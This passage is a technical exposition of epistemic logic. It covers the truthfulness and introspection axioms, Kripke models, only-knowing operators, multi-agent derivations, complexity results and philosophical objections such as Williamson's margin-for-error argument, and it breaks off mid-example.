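# Truthfulness, positive introspection and negative introspection as axioms of knowledge, and their conflicts with only knowing

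## What do the three axioms say, and what does it mean to know only something?

Epistemic logic is the branch of modal logic that studies reasoning about knowledge and belief. It starts from propositional logic, which combines atomic statements such as "it is raining" using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→), and adds an operator for each agent. The formula K_A φ means that agent A knows φ. Because φ can itself contain such operators, the language can also express what A knows about B's knowledge and about A's own. Philosophers began the subject in the 1950s and 1960s. Game theorists and computer scientists took it up later, since players in a game and processes in a network often have to act on what they know about each other's information.

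Most systems add assumptions about knowledge, and three are common. Under truthfulness, whatever an agent knows is true. Under positive introspection, an agent knows what it knows, and under negative introspection, it knows what it does not know. Another operator, only knowing, dates from the 1980s. O_A φ means that A knows φ and nothing beyond what follows from φ, which is roughly the position of a computer program with a fixed stock of stored information. Some combinations of the axioms and the operator are contradictory, even though each looks harmless on its own, and which combinations are contradictory depends on details of the definitions.

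Writers on the subject use "know" loosely. In *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, Halpern and Lakemeyer say the reader can replace "know" with "believe" throughout, and the formalism is the same for both.

### Possible worlds

The standard meaning of K_A goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). An agent with incomplete information cannot tell which of several situations is the real one. The agent knows exactly what is true in all of them.

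*Epistemic Logic*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with Ava, who has two cards face down in front of her from a deck of red and black cards. Let p stand for "the first card is red" and q for "the second card is red". There are four possible worlds, written pq, p¬q, ¬pq and ¬p¬q. Before Ava looks at either card, all four are compatible with her information. If she turns over the first card and it is red, the two worlds where it is black are ruled out, leaving pq and p¬q. The first card is red in both, so she knows p. The second card is red in one and black in the other, so she knows neither q nor ¬q.

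A Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke, makes this exact. It consists of a set W of worlds, a valuation that fixes which atomic statements are true at each world, and for every agent A an accessibility relation R_A between worlds. The notation w R_A v means that at world w, agent A considers v possible. Negation, conjunction and the rest work inside each world as in ordinary logic. The clause for knowledge is:

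K_A φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w R_A v.

The valuation specifies the colours of the cards at each world, and the relation alone represents Ava's information. Two worlds can therefore agree on every atomic fact and still be different worlds. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Bob, who is going to be late for an interview with Alice and has left a message asking a mutual friend to warn her. In one world the friend has passed the message on, and Alice knows that Bob will be late. In another the friend has not, and Alice does not know. Bob is late in both, so the plain facts about who arrives on time are the same.

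Even without any of the axioms, the clause implies that A knows every logical consequence of what A knows. If φ is true at all the worlds A considers possible, and ψ follows from φ, then ψ is true at all of them too. Nobody knows that much, so *Epistemic Logic* reads K_A as implicit knowledge, meaning the information that an agent's knowledge carries, whether or not the agent has worked it out.

### The three axioms and their conditions

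In a bare Kripke model the accessibility relation can be any relation at all. Each of the three axioms matches a restriction on it.

Truthfulness, or axiom T, is the formula K_A φ → φ. It holds whenever the relation is reflexive, meaning that every world is accessible from itself. If φ is true at every world accessible from w, and w is one of those worlds, then φ is true at w. Without reflexivity the axiom can fail. For example, if the second card is black but Ava misread it and considers only the world pq possible, then K_A q is true at the real world p¬q, where q is false. In everyday terms, she has a false belief.

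Positive introspection, or axiom 4, is K_A φ → K_A K_A φ. It corresponds to transitivity of the accessibility relation: if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w. Suppose K_A φ is true at w, and take any world v accessible from w and any world u accessible from v. By transitivity, u is accessible from w, so φ is true at u. Since u was arbitrary, K_A φ is true at v, and since v was arbitrary, K_A K_A φ is true at w. Without transitivity, φ may be true at every world accessible from w but false at a world accessible from one of those worlds. A then knows φ at w but considers it possible that A does not know φ.

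Negative introspection, or axiom 5, is ¬K_A φ → K_A ¬K_A φ. It corresponds to the accessibility relation being Euclidean, which means that whenever v and u are both accessible from w, u is accessible from v. If A does not know φ at w, then φ is false at some world u accessible from w. Because the relation is Euclidean, u is also accessible from every world v accessible from w, so A does not know φ at any such v. Therefore, A knows at w that A does not know φ.

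A model with two worlds, w and v, can violate negative introspection while satisfying the other two axioms. Each world is accessible from itself, and v is accessible from w, but w is not accessible from v. This relation is reflexive and transitive, so truthfulness and positive introspection hold. Let φ be true only at v. At w the agent does not know φ, because it considers w possible and φ is false there. At v the agent knows φ, because it considers only v possible. Since the agent at w considers v possible, it does not know that it does not know φ.

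Logicians name the resulting systems after their axioms or by older labels:

| Logic | Axioms | Accessibility relation |
|---|---|---|
| K45 | 4 and 5 | transitive and Euclidean |
| S4 | T and 4 | reflexive and transitive |
| S5 | T, 4 and 5 | equivalence relation |

A subscript n, as in S5_n, means that n agents each satisfy the axioms. In S5, T and 5 together imply 4. If v is accessible from w, then w is also accessible from itself by reflexivity, so the Euclidean condition makes w accessible from v, and the relation is symmetric. Symmetry and the Euclidean condition then give transitivity. The relation is therefore an equivalence relation, which divides the worlds into separate groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. After Ava turns the first card, pq and p¬q are in one group and the two worlds with a black first card are in the other.

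In K45, the accessibility relation is transitive and Euclidean, so every world that A considers possible at w has exactly the same accessible worlds as w. Transitivity ensures that no worlds are added, and the Euclidean condition ensures that none are missing. A's epistemic state, meaning everything A knows and does not know, is therefore a single set of worlds that is the same from each of its members. This is important for only knowing, and Halpern and Lakemeyer use it to describe a one-agent situation as a set of worlds plus the real world. If the real world must belong to the set, the logic is S5. If it need not, the agent can be wrong, which is why most logicians treat K45 as a logic of belief. K45 even permits the empty set, the state of an agent who considers no world possible and so "knows" every statement, including contradictions.

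### Entailment and satisfiability

A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some world, and φ entails ψ if ψ is true at every world where φ is true. An unsatisfiable formula entails every formula, since it is true at no world.

Both definitions quantify over a collection of worlds. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use a class of models, such as all those with reflexive and transitive relations, and call a formula satisfiable in the class if it is true at some world of some model in it. Cramer, Pollaci and Bogaerts (2023), in *Mathematical Foundations for Joining Only Knowing and Common Knowledge*, instead fix a single very large Kripke structure and evaluate formulas at its worlds. The second method suits only knowing better, because a claim about everything an agent does not know must cover worlds the agent has ruled out, and the model must contain those worlds.

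Entailment depends on the axioms. Adding an axiom rules out worlds or models, so fewer formulas are satisfiable and more entailments hold. For example, K_A p ∧ ¬p is satisfiable in K45, where it means that A is mistaken about p, but unsatisfiable in S4 and S5. So K_A p entails p in S4 and S5 but not in K45. If only knowing φ is defined as knowing nothing beyond what follows from φ, then changing the axioms may change what an agent who only knows φ is supposed to know.

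### Knowing at most and knowing only

The formula K_A p sets a lower limit on A's knowledge. Halpern and Lakemeyer read their version of the operator as "knows at least", because an agent who knows p may also know p ∧ q, and nothing in K_A p excludes it. The missing upper limit is the job of a companion operator M_A, "A knows at most". Cramer and colleagues give it the following clause:

M_A φ is true at w if and only if every world v in W at which φ is true satisfies w R_A v.

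K_A φ is true when φ holds in every accessible world, meaning every world that A thinks might be the real one. M_A φ is true when every world where φ holds is accessible. If A knew something more than φ, A would have excluded some world where φ holds, so M_A φ would be false.

Only knowing is the conjunction of the two, O_A φ = K_A φ ∧ M_A φ. It is true at w if and only if the worlds accessible from w are exactly the worlds where φ is true.

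Ava's cards show the difference. Suppose both cards are red, so that the real world is pq, and compare what she might have found out:

| Worlds Ava considers possible | What she has learned | K_A p | M_A p | O_A p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q | nothing | false | true | false |
| pq, p¬q, ¬pq | at least one card is red | false | true | false |
| pq, p¬q | the first card is red | true | true | true |
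| pq | both cards are red | true | false | false |
| pq, ¬pq | the second card is red | false | false | false |

The states {pq, p¬q} and {pq} both satisfy K_A p, since p is true at every world in each, but only {pq, p¬q} satisfies O_A p. In {pq}, Ava has ruled out p¬q, a world where p is true, and she could only have done so by knowing that the second card is red. All she knows in {pq} is p ∧ q.

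In the top row, Ava knows nothing, which counts as knowing at most p, just as someone with no money has at most ten pounds. In this state she only knows ⊤, the formula that is true everywhere. Four worlds have sixteen subsets, so there are sixteen epistemic states if the empty set counts as one. Four of them satisfy K_A p (the subsets of {pq, p¬q}), four satisfy M_A p (the sets that contain both pq and p¬q), and exactly one satisfies both. There are also sixteen propositional formulas in p and q up to logical equivalence, and each is the only thing known in exactly one state.

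This result depends on W containing all four worlds. In a model whose only worlds are pq and ¬p¬q, O_A p is true in the state {pq}, since pq is the only p-world, yet the agent also knows q. The clauses for M_A and O_A therefore capture "nothing more" only in a model with a world for every possibility. Such a model is easy to build when φ concerns only plain facts. Once φ may concern the knowledge of agents, W needs worlds that differ only in what someone knows, like the two in the story of Alice and Bob. Building a large enough W then becomes a difficult mathematical problem, which takes up most of the paper by Cramer and colleagues.

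Older work expresses the same idea with an operator N_A, where N_A ψ is true when ψ holds at every world A does not consider possible. Halpern and Lakemeyer define O_A φ as K_A φ ∧ N_A ¬φ (they write L for K_A). If φ is false at every world A excludes, then A considers possible every world where φ is true, so M_A φ = N_A ¬φ. N_A is awkward to read because N_A φ means that A knows at most ¬φ. The two approaches also differ when φ itself mentions A's knowledge. Halpern and Lakemeyer, following the original one-agent logic, evaluate φ at the excluded worlds with A's actual epistemic state held fixed, while Cramer and colleagues use whatever A knows at each of those worlds. They agree on formulas such as p. In many other books, including van Ditmarsch and colleagues', M_a φ means "a considers φ possible", which is a different operator.

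### Why anyone wanted the operator

Interest in an upper limit on knowledge came from artificial intelligence research on common-sense reasoning. People draw conclusions from what they do not know, and Moore's *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985) proposed autoepistemic logic for an ideally rational agent who reasons about its own beliefs in this way. Moore explains why he thinks he has no older brother, in the text that also forms an appendix to his *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985). Nobody ever told him so, but he believes that he would know about an older brother if he had one. He knows of none, so he concludes that he has none.

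Written out with b for "A has an older brother", the reasoning goes like this.

1. K_A (b → K_A b): A knows that, if there were a brother, A would know.
2. ¬K_A b: A does not know of a brother.
3. K_A ¬K_A b, from line 2 by negative introspection.
4. K_A ¬b, from lines 1 and 3, because knowledge is closed under logical consequence.

The argument needs negative introspection, because without line 3 A would still be ignorant but could not reason from that ignorance. Moore distinguishes this from default reasoning, in which someone who knows that most graduates of a certain university are eldest sons guesses that a particular graduate is one. Better information may overturn that guess, but the conclusion about the brother is not a guess, given the premise that A would know. The reasoning is still nonmonotonic, meaning that more premises can yield fewer conclusions, because the content of "I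 don't know of any" changes with the reasoner's beliefs.

An outsider who learns only that line 1 is true cannot derive line 2, because A may know about a brother as well. The outsider also needs to know that line 1 describes all that A knows on the matter. To express that "all" in the logical language, Hector Levesque (1987), in *All I Know*, extended a logic of belief so that a formula could express that an agent believes only a certain proposition. The aim was to recover patterns of nonmonotonic reasoning using only the classical notions of satisfiability, validity and implication. The full paper, *All I know* (1990), has an operator O, where O H means that H is all the agent believes. In practice H is a knowledge base, the list of sentences a program has stored, and O H describes the program's epistemic state completely. Whether the program knows some ψ, or fails to know it, then depends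 on what O H entails.

In the card example, O_A p entails ¬K_A q, while O_A (p ∧ q) entails K_A q. Adding q to the knowledge base removes the conclusion that A doesn't know q, even though the entailment relation is the ordinary one.

### Principle (M)

The step from O_A p to ¬K_A q is an instance of a general rule. Among the properties that Cramer and colleagues rely on to show that their operator has its intended meaning is one they label (M):

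If φ does not entail ψ, then M_A φ entails ¬K_A ψ.

This closely matches the English, since to know at most φ is to know nothing beyond what follows from φ. It is also a direct consequence of the clause for M_A. If φ does not entail ψ, there is a world v in W where φ is true and ψ is false. Suppose M_A φ is true at w. Then every world where φ is true is accessible from w, including v. So A considers possible a world where ψ is false, and does not know ψ.

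Together with the closure of knowledge under consequence, (M) ensures that O_A φ determines, for every formula ψ, whether A knows ψ. If φ entails ψ, then O_A φ entails K_A ψ, because A knows φ and whatever follows from it. If φ does not entail ψ, then O_A φ entails ¬K_A ψ. K_A φ alone gives only the first of these entailments. For example, if Ava only knows p, she knows p ∨ q, which follows from p, but she does not know q or ¬q, neither of which follows from p.

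Cramer and colleagues pair (M) with the requirement that O_A φ be satisfiable for every φ, so that any statement could be all that some agent knows. This requirement is natural, since a description of a knowledge base is of little use if no agent could fit it. Both conditions apply to every formula of the language, including formulas about A's own knowledge, such as K_A p and ¬K_A p.

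## What does each axiom add when several agents reason about one another?

For an agent who reasons only about itself, the introspection axioms make nested knowledge redundant. In S5, K_A K_A p is equivalent to K_A p, and K_A ¬K_A p is equivalent to ¬K_A p. K_A also distributes over an "or" when one side is about A's own knowledge, so K_A (K_A p ∨ q) is equivalent to K_A p ∨ K_A q. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that equivalences like these let us rewrite any one-agent formula so that no K_A stands inside another.

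With a second agent, nested knowledge operators can't always be reduced to a single one. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) contrasts the two cases in KD45, the usual logic of belief, where K_A K_A collapses into K_A but K_A K_B does not. KD45 is K45 plus axiom D, K_A φ → ¬K_A ¬φ, which rules out agents who "know" contradictions.

The order of the agents matters too. In *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) work through the puzzle of two generals who must attack together and can communicate only by messenger. General A decides to attack at dawn (d) and sends word to B, and the messenger gets through. B now knows d, and knows that A knows d. But A cannot rule out that the enemy caught the messenger, so A does not know that B knows d. K_B K_A d is therefore true and K_A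 K_B d is false, although both generals satisfy all three axioms. Burigana and colleagues have to add K_A K_B φ → K_B K_A φ as a separate axiom when they want it to hold for teams that act in full view of one another.

Truthfulness and the two introspection axioms each mention a single agent, but two principles shared by every system discussed here let agents apply them to one another. By necessitation, if φ is provable, then so is K_A φ. By distribution, K_A (φ → ψ) → (K_A φ → K_A ψ). Together they give a rule usually called monotonicity: if φ → ψ is provable, then so is K_A φ → K_A ψ. The implication must be provable, because A may not know an implication that is true but not provable. Since B's axioms are provable, A knows that they hold for B and can reason with them.

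### Truthfulness

One application of monotonicity shows what truthfulness does between agents.

1. K_B p → p. Truthfulness for B.
2. K_A K_B p → K_A p. From line 1 by monotonicity.

If Ava knows that Ben knows the card is red, then Ava knows that the card is red. This inference requires the truthfulness axiom for Ben but not for Ava. In a longer chain such as K_A K_B K_C p, truthfulness lets us remove any of the operators, so K_A K_C p and K_B p both follow. These inferences fail for belief in K45, because Ava may believe that Ben believes the card is red and also think that he misread it.

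Truthfulness also limits what agents can know about each other. Suppose the card is black and Ava knows that Ben considers red possible. With p for "the card is red", that is K_A ¬K_B ¬p ∧ ¬p. This can be true, for instance if Ava has looked at the card and watched Ben not look, but Ben can never know it. If he did, he would know that Ava knows that he considers red possible, so by truthfulness he would consider red possible. But he would also know that the card is black, which rules out considering red possible. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* uses this example and traces it to the Moore sentence, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, which has the form "p is false, but I consider it possible". By truthfulness, K_A ¬K_B ¬p implies ¬K_B ¬p, so the statement implies a Moore sentence about Ben.

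### Symmetry and positive introspection from truthfulness and negative introspection

The introspection axioms alone add little to what one agent can infer about another. If Ava knows that Ben knows p, positive introspection for Ben lets her conclude that Ben knows that he knows p. If she knows that Ben does not know p, negative introspection lets her conclude that he knows that he does not know it. She learns nothing new about p itself from either inference. The introspection axioms add more when combined with truthfulness, and the simplest case involves one agent.

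Truthfulness and negative introspection imply positive introspection, as shown earlier with the accessibility relations of S5. One can also derive this from the axioms alone, using axiom B, φ → K_A ¬K_A ¬φ. This means that if φ is true, then A knows that A considers φ possible. Axiom B, also called symmetry, corresponds to symmetric accessibility relations. The following derivation is essentially the one in the Open Logic Project's *Proofs in Modal Systems*.

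1. K_A ¬φ → ¬φ. Truthfulness, applied to ¬φ.
2. φ → ¬K_A ¬φ. Contraposition of line 1.
3. ¬K_A ¬φ → K_A ¬K_A ¬φ. Negative introspection, applied to ¬φ.
4. φ → K_A ¬K_A ¬φ. From lines 2 and 3. This is symmetry.
5. K_A φ → K_A ¬K_A ¬K_A φ. Line 4, with K_A φ in place of φ.
6. ¬K_A φ → K_A ¬K_A φ. Negative introspection.
7. ¬K_A ¬K_A φ → K_A φ. Contraposition of line 6.
8. K_A ¬K_A ¬K_A φ → K_A K_A φ. From line 7 by monotonicity.
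9. K_A φ → K_A K_A φ. From lines 5 and 8. This is positive introspection.

Line 7 is the main step. An agent with negative introspection who did not know φ would know that it did not, so if it cannot rule out knowing φ, it does know φ. By line 5, any agent who knows φ also knows that it cannot rule out knowing φ. Line 8 concludes that such an agent knows that it knows φ.

So someone who accepts truthfulness but doubts positive introspection must also give up negative introspection. Without truthfulness, the derivation fails at line 1. If Ava misreads a black card and is certain that it is red, then "the card is black" is true but she does not consider it possible, so symmetry fails. K45 therefore needs positive introspection as a separate axiom. Truthfulness and positive introspection together do not imply negative introspection, as the two-world model with a one-way arrow showed.

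### Learning about others by introspection

Two further derivations have consequences for pairs of agents. Both need truthfulness for B and one introspection axiom for A.

Suppose first that A has negative introspection.

1. K_B K_A q → K_A q. Truthfulness for B.
2. ¬K_A q → ¬K_B K_A q. Contraposition of line 1.
3. K_A ¬K_A q → K_A ¬K_B K_A q. From line 2 by monotonicity.
4. ¬K_A q → K_A ¬K_A q. Negative introspection for A.
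5. ¬K_A q → K_A ¬K_B K_A q. From lines 4 and 3.

Together with truthfulness, negative introspection implies that if A does not know q, then A knows that B does not know that A knows q. Positive introspection and truthfulness imply that if A knows q, then A knows that B does not know that A does not know q.

1. K_B ¬K_A p → ¬K_A p. Truthfulness for B.
2. K_A p → ¬K_B ¬K_A p. Contraposition of line 1.
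3. K_A K_A p → K_A ¬K_B ¬K_A p. From line 2 by monotonicity.
4. K_A p → K_A K_A p. Positive introspection for A.
5. K_A p → K_A ¬K_B ¬K_A p. From lines 4 and 3.

If A knows p, then A knows that B does not know that A is ignorant of p.

Ava has not looked at the second card, and she knows by introspection that she does not know its colour. Truthfulness means that nobody can know something false, so she can conclude that Ben does not know that she knows the card is red, whatever he has seen. She has never met Ben and has no evidence about him, but she has learned something about his knowledge by examining her own.

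Belief is different, because in K45 Ava can believe that she has no opinion about the card and still suspect that Ben wrongly takes her to have one. The information about Ben that Ava gets from the axioms of knowledge is awkward for only knowing, since an agent who knows only a plain fact about a card should know nothing about Ben beyond what follows from that fact.

### When introspection makes no difference

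Much reasoning about other agents does not use introspection, as the muddy children puzzle shows. Three children can see one another's foreheads but not their own, and only children 1 and 2 have mud on theirs. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy and asks any child who knows that she is muddy to step forward. Nobody does. Child 1 can now work out that she is muddy. If she were clean, child 2 would have seen that both other children were clean, known from the announcement that she herself was muddy, and stepped forward.

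Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019), in *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, formally derive child 1's reasoning in ten lines, using only necessitation, distribution and propositional logic, without truthfulness or introspection. Standard reasoning in games looks similar, because a player's best move depends on what the opponents will do, which depends on what they believe about others. Ding and colleagues show that if players are rational and have the right beliefs about each other's rationality, they will choose strategies that survive the usual test of rationality, even if none of them has any belief about their own rationality.

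Such arguments use formulas like K_A K_B K_A p but not K_A K_A p. Ding and colleagues call a formula agent-alternating if any two nested operators for the same agent have another agent's operator between them. K_A (p ∧ K_B q) and K_A K_B K_A p qualify. K_A K_A p does not, and neither does K_A (K_B K_A p ∧ K_A q), because its last K_A is directly inside the first. The introspection axioms are not agent-alternating, but they might still have agent-alternating consequences that don't follow from the other axioms.

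For belief, Ding and colleagues start from K, which has only necessitation and distribution, or from KD, which adds axiom D. Adding positive introspection, negative introspection or both makes no new agent-alternating formula provable, and neither does adding symmetry.

The proof takes a formula that is true at some world in an arbitrary model and rebuilds the model. The new worlds are the routes from that starting world that never take two steps in a row for the same agent. When a route ends with a step for A, the next operator in an agent-alternating formula belongs to another agent, so evaluating the formula there doesn't depend on what A considers possible. Ding and colleagues can therefore let A consider possible exactly the worlds that A considered possible one step earlier. This makes all the relations transitive and Euclidean, and every agent-alternating formula keeps its truth value.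 Any agent-alternating formula that is satisfiable in K is therefore satisfiable in K45, so K45 proves no more of these formulas than K does.

Introspection matters so little here for a second reason. In K45, every formula is equivalent to an agent-alternating one, much as one-agent formulas are equivalent to unnested ones. The two introspection axioms justify that rewriting, and K is enough for reasoning about the resulting formulas.

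Truthfulness changes this because it makes every world accessible from itself for every agent. A route can then take a step for A, stay at the same world for B and take another step for A, so the operator for B no longer separates the two operators for A. Ding and colleagues find that adding positive introspection, symmetry or both introspection axioms to T, the logic with truthfulness and no introspection, gives three different sets of agent-alternating theorems, each larger than T's.

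One of their separating formulas is, in an equivalent form, ¬p → K_A ¬K_B K_A p: if p is false, then A knows that B does not know that A knows p. S5 proves it. If p is false, then by truthfulness A does not know p, and the rest is the consequence of negative introspection derived above. S4 does not prove it, and the countermodel has two worlds:

| World | p | Worlds A considers possible | Worlds B considers possible |
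|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | w and v | w |
| v | true | v | v |

Both relations are reflexive and transitive, as S4 requires. At v, A and B each consider only v possible, so A knows p and B knows that A knows p. At w, p is false, but A considers v possible. A therefore cannot rule out that B knows that A knows p, and the formula fails. With negative introspection, A would have to consider w possible at v, and so would not know p there.

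The consequence of positive introspection, K_A p → K_A ¬K_B ¬K_A p, is another of their separating formulas. It holds in S4 but not in the logic with truthfulness and symmetry alone. The countermodel has three worlds in a row, with p false only at the far end. At each world, A considers possible that world and its immediate neighbours, while B always knows which world is actual. A therefore knows p at the near end but not in the middle, where B knows that A does not know p. Since A at the near end cannot exclude the middle world, the formula fails there.

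To make introspection irrelevant for truthful knowledge as well, Ding and colleagues have to forbid any operator for an agent inside another operator for the same agent, even when other agents' operators come between them. On these agent-nonrepeating formulas, S5 proves no more than T. They point out that this fragment is very weak, since with three agents its formulas can nest at most three deep. They also do not claim that introspection never matters in practice. For example, Robert Aumann's theorem, that people with the same prior beliefs cannot agree to disagree, fails without positive introspection.

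### Common belief and common knowledge

Common knowledge of φ, written C φ, means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. In a Kripke model, C φ is true at w if φ is true at every world reachable from w in one or more steps, where each step may follow any agent's accessibility relation. If the agents have beliefs rather than knowledge, the same definition gives common belief.

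Common belief in φ includes K_A K_A φ, so it reintroduces the nesting that agent-alternating formulas exclude. Ding and colleagues give an example that depends on negative introspection. Suppose A has no opinion about p. Then it cannot be common belief that p, if true, is commonly believed. A considers two worlds possible, u where p is true and v where p is false. Negative introspection makes accessibility Euclidean, so v is accessible from u, and p is therefore true at u but not commonly believed there. Without negative introspection, everyone at u might consider only u possible, and the conclusion would not follow.

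Whether a group has negative introspection depends on truthfulness. If every agent satisfies S5, then so does common knowledge (C), because each agent's relation is symmetric and one can retrace any path. Common belief among KD45 agents keeps axiom D and positive introspection but loses negative introspection, even though each agent has it. Suppose Ann believes that p is common belief between her and Bob, while Bob believes that ¬p is common belief between them. Then p is not common belief, since Bob does not believe it. But Ann believes that p is common belief, so it is not common belief that p is not common belief.

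The full logic of common belief in this setting was unknown until recently. Since negative introspection fails only in part, C must satisfy some weaker principle, and logicians already knew that it satisfies C(C φ → φ). This says it is common belief that whatever is commonly believed is true, even when some common beliefs are false. Andreas Herzig conjectured that this principle, together with D and positive introspection, completely characterises common belief. In *Common Belief Revisited*, Ågotnes (2026) proved that a complete characterisation needs exactly one more axiom, which depends on the number of agents.

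By the missing axiom for two agents, if each of three statements is true at some reachable world, then there is a reachable world from which one can reach a world where one of the statements is true and a world where another is true. The proof starts with a path to each of the three worlds. Since there are only two agents, two of the paths begin with a step for the same agent. By the Euclidean condition, the worlds where those two steps arrive are accessible from each other, so both destinations can be reached from one of them. For n agents, the same argument uses n + 1 statements. Ågotnes also shows that the logic has no such extra axiom if the number of agents is not fixed in advance, and that if C φ also requires φ to be true at the actual world, the logic of C is exactly S4. So even when common belief has to be true, it lacks negative introspection unless the individual agents' beliefs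 have to be true as well.

Whether an individual agent satisfies negative introspection can also depend on what the group knows. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) model agents who may not know one another's strategies. An agent who is not informed of another's strategy may think it possible that she is. She then does not know what the other will do next, and does not know that she does not know it, which violates negative introspection. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that individual negative introspection holds when all strategies are common knowledge.

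### The computational cost

Having several agents rather than one also affects how hard it is for a computer to reason in these logics. The standard measure is the difficulty of the satisfiability problem, the task of deciding whether a given formula can be true. For propositional logic this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but no quick general method of finding one is known. A harder class, PSPACE, contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Problems in EXPTIME may take exponential time.

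Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, find that with one agent, any combination of truthfulness, the two introspection axioms and D makes satisfiability NP-complete if it includes negative introspection and PSPACE-complete if it does not. With negative introspection, a satisfiable formula always has a model with no more worlds than the formula has symbols. In K45, that model is a starting world plus one set of worlds, all accessible from one another and from the start. An algorithm can guess such a model and check it quickly, which puts the problem in NP. Without negative introspection, different accessible worlds can have different worlds accessible from them, and a model that small may not exist.

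A second agent removes this advantage. *Complexity results for modal logic with recursion via translations and tableaux* (2023) lists satisfiability as PSPACE-complete for more than one agent under any combination of D, T, 4 and 5. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the corresponding results when the language includes common knowledge:

| Logic | One agent | Two or more agents | Two or more agents, with common knowledge |
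|---|---|---|---|
| K, T, S4 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| KD45, S5 | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The agent-alternating results help to explain the middle column. In KD45, two consecutive steps for A reach only worlds that one step already reaches. But steps that alternate between A and B can reach new worlds each time, so models can again branch at every level.

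Planning is harder still. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of actions and messages will bring about a given state of knowledge, such as each general knowing that the other will attack. In S5 with several agents this is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every case. Burigana and colleagues add the axiom K_A K_B φ → K_B K_A φ, which bounds the size of the models and makes the problem decidable.

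## Is knowledge really truthful and introspective?

Almost no philosophers dispute truthfulness. Positive introspection has had able defenders and critics for sixty years. San, in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, describes the consensus against negative introspection as near unanimous. Even so, S5, which includes all three axioms, is the usual choice in technical work on knowledge.

### Truthfulness

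Truthfulness separates knowledge from belief. People once believed that the Sun circles the Earth, but nobody knew it, because it is false. If Ava claims to know that a card is red and it turns out to be black, we conclude that she only thought she knew. San calls the axiom beyond dispute. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, considers dropping it to escape a paradox described below, but decides against this because it would contradict the whole history of Western philosophy.

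Researchers who leave out the truthfulness axiom are usually modelling something other than knowledge in this strict sense. In Pardo and Schneider (2017), *Model Checking Social Network Models*, each user of a social network has a store of statements. Alice's store may contain "Bob and Charlie are friends" even if they are not. Pardo and Schneider acknowledge that this is belief, but they write "know" because privacy policies sound more natural that way.

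### Hintikka's defence of positive introspection

Hintikka accepted positive introspection, arguing that whatever circumstances justify someone in saying "I know" also justify saying "I know that I know". He meant this as a claim about the concept of knowledge, not about what people find when they look into their own minds.

Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada (2019) summarise two early objections to positive introspection in *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models*. In the first, a person fails to answer a question and then answers it correctly a moment later, so it seems that she knew the answer all along without knowing that she knew it. The second is that knowing that one knows requires an understanding of what knowledge is, which knowing an ordinary fact does not. Both objections concern what goes on in a person's head, so they have less force if K_A φ means that A's information settles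 φ, whether or not A has worked this out.

Defenders also point to the role of positive introspection in coordination. San illustrates this with a team that must disarm a bomb from separate terminals. The bomb explodes if some members enter the code and others do not. If headquarters sends the code over an open channel, they all enter it. If headquarters sends it to each member privately, and each assumes that the others have not received it, nobody enters it. Everyone knows the code in both cases, but only the open channel makes it common knowledge.

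Positive introspection helps to explain how people reach higher levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge. Suppose you and I are in the same position regarding φ, so that you know whatever I know about it, and vice versa. If I know φ, then I know that I know it, so you also know that I know it. Repeating the argument gives every further level.

### The margin-for-error argument

Timothy Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) is harder to answer, because it concerns the information itself. Suppose Ava looks from a distance at a tree that is 100 inches tall. She can see that it is not 102 inches tall, but she cannot tell a tree from one that is an inch taller. So if the tree is 101 inches tall, for all she knows it is 102. Equivalently, if she knows that it is not 102 inches tall, it is not 101. The same holds for every other height, and Ava knows this because she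 has thought about her eyesight.

Write h100 for "the tree is 100 inches tall", and so on. The argument, in San's version, runs as follows.

1. K_A ¬h102. Ava can see this.
2. K_A K_A ¬h102. From line 1 by positive introspection.
3. K_A (K_A ¬h102 → ¬h101). Ava knows her margin for error.
4. K_A ¬h101. From lines 2 and 3 by distribution.
5. K_A K_A ¬h101. From line 4 by positive introspection.
6. K_A (K_A ¬h101 → ¬h100). Ava knows her margin for error.
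7. K_A ¬h100. From lines 5 and 6 by distribution.
8. ¬h100. From line 7 by truthfulness.

But the tree is 100 inches tall. If Ava had started by knowing that it is not 150 inches tall, the argument would have taken fifty rounds instead of two and reached the same conclusion.

The matching Kripke model has one world for each height, and at each world Ava considers that height and the heights one inch either side possible. At 100 she considers 99, 100 and 101 possible, so she knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall. At 101 she would not know this, and since she considers 101 possible, she does not know that she knows it. The accessibility relation is reflexive but not transitive.

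The argument applies only where knowledge is inexact. When Ava turns over a card, she sees red or black, with no series of barely distinguishable colours in between. Many of the games and computer systems that logicians describe with S4 and S5 involve exact knowledge of this kind. For measurement, eyesight and memory, someone who wants to keep positive introspection has to deny that Ava knows her margin for error or replace the model. Stalnaker, and Cohen and Comesaña, have proposed models of inexact knowledge in which positive introspection holds.

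### Knowing that one believes

Tarnowski's (2026) reply, *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows*, accepts the argument about knowledge but limits its consequences. It finds two arguments in Williamson's work, the one about the tree and another that also applies the margin for error to self-knowledge. In Tarnowski's example of the second, the short-sighted Mr Magoo is looking at a clock with one hand and no markings. At four o'clock he knows that it is not six. If he knows that he knows this, then by the extended margin he would still know it a minute later. After 120 such steps, he would know at six o'clock that it is not six.

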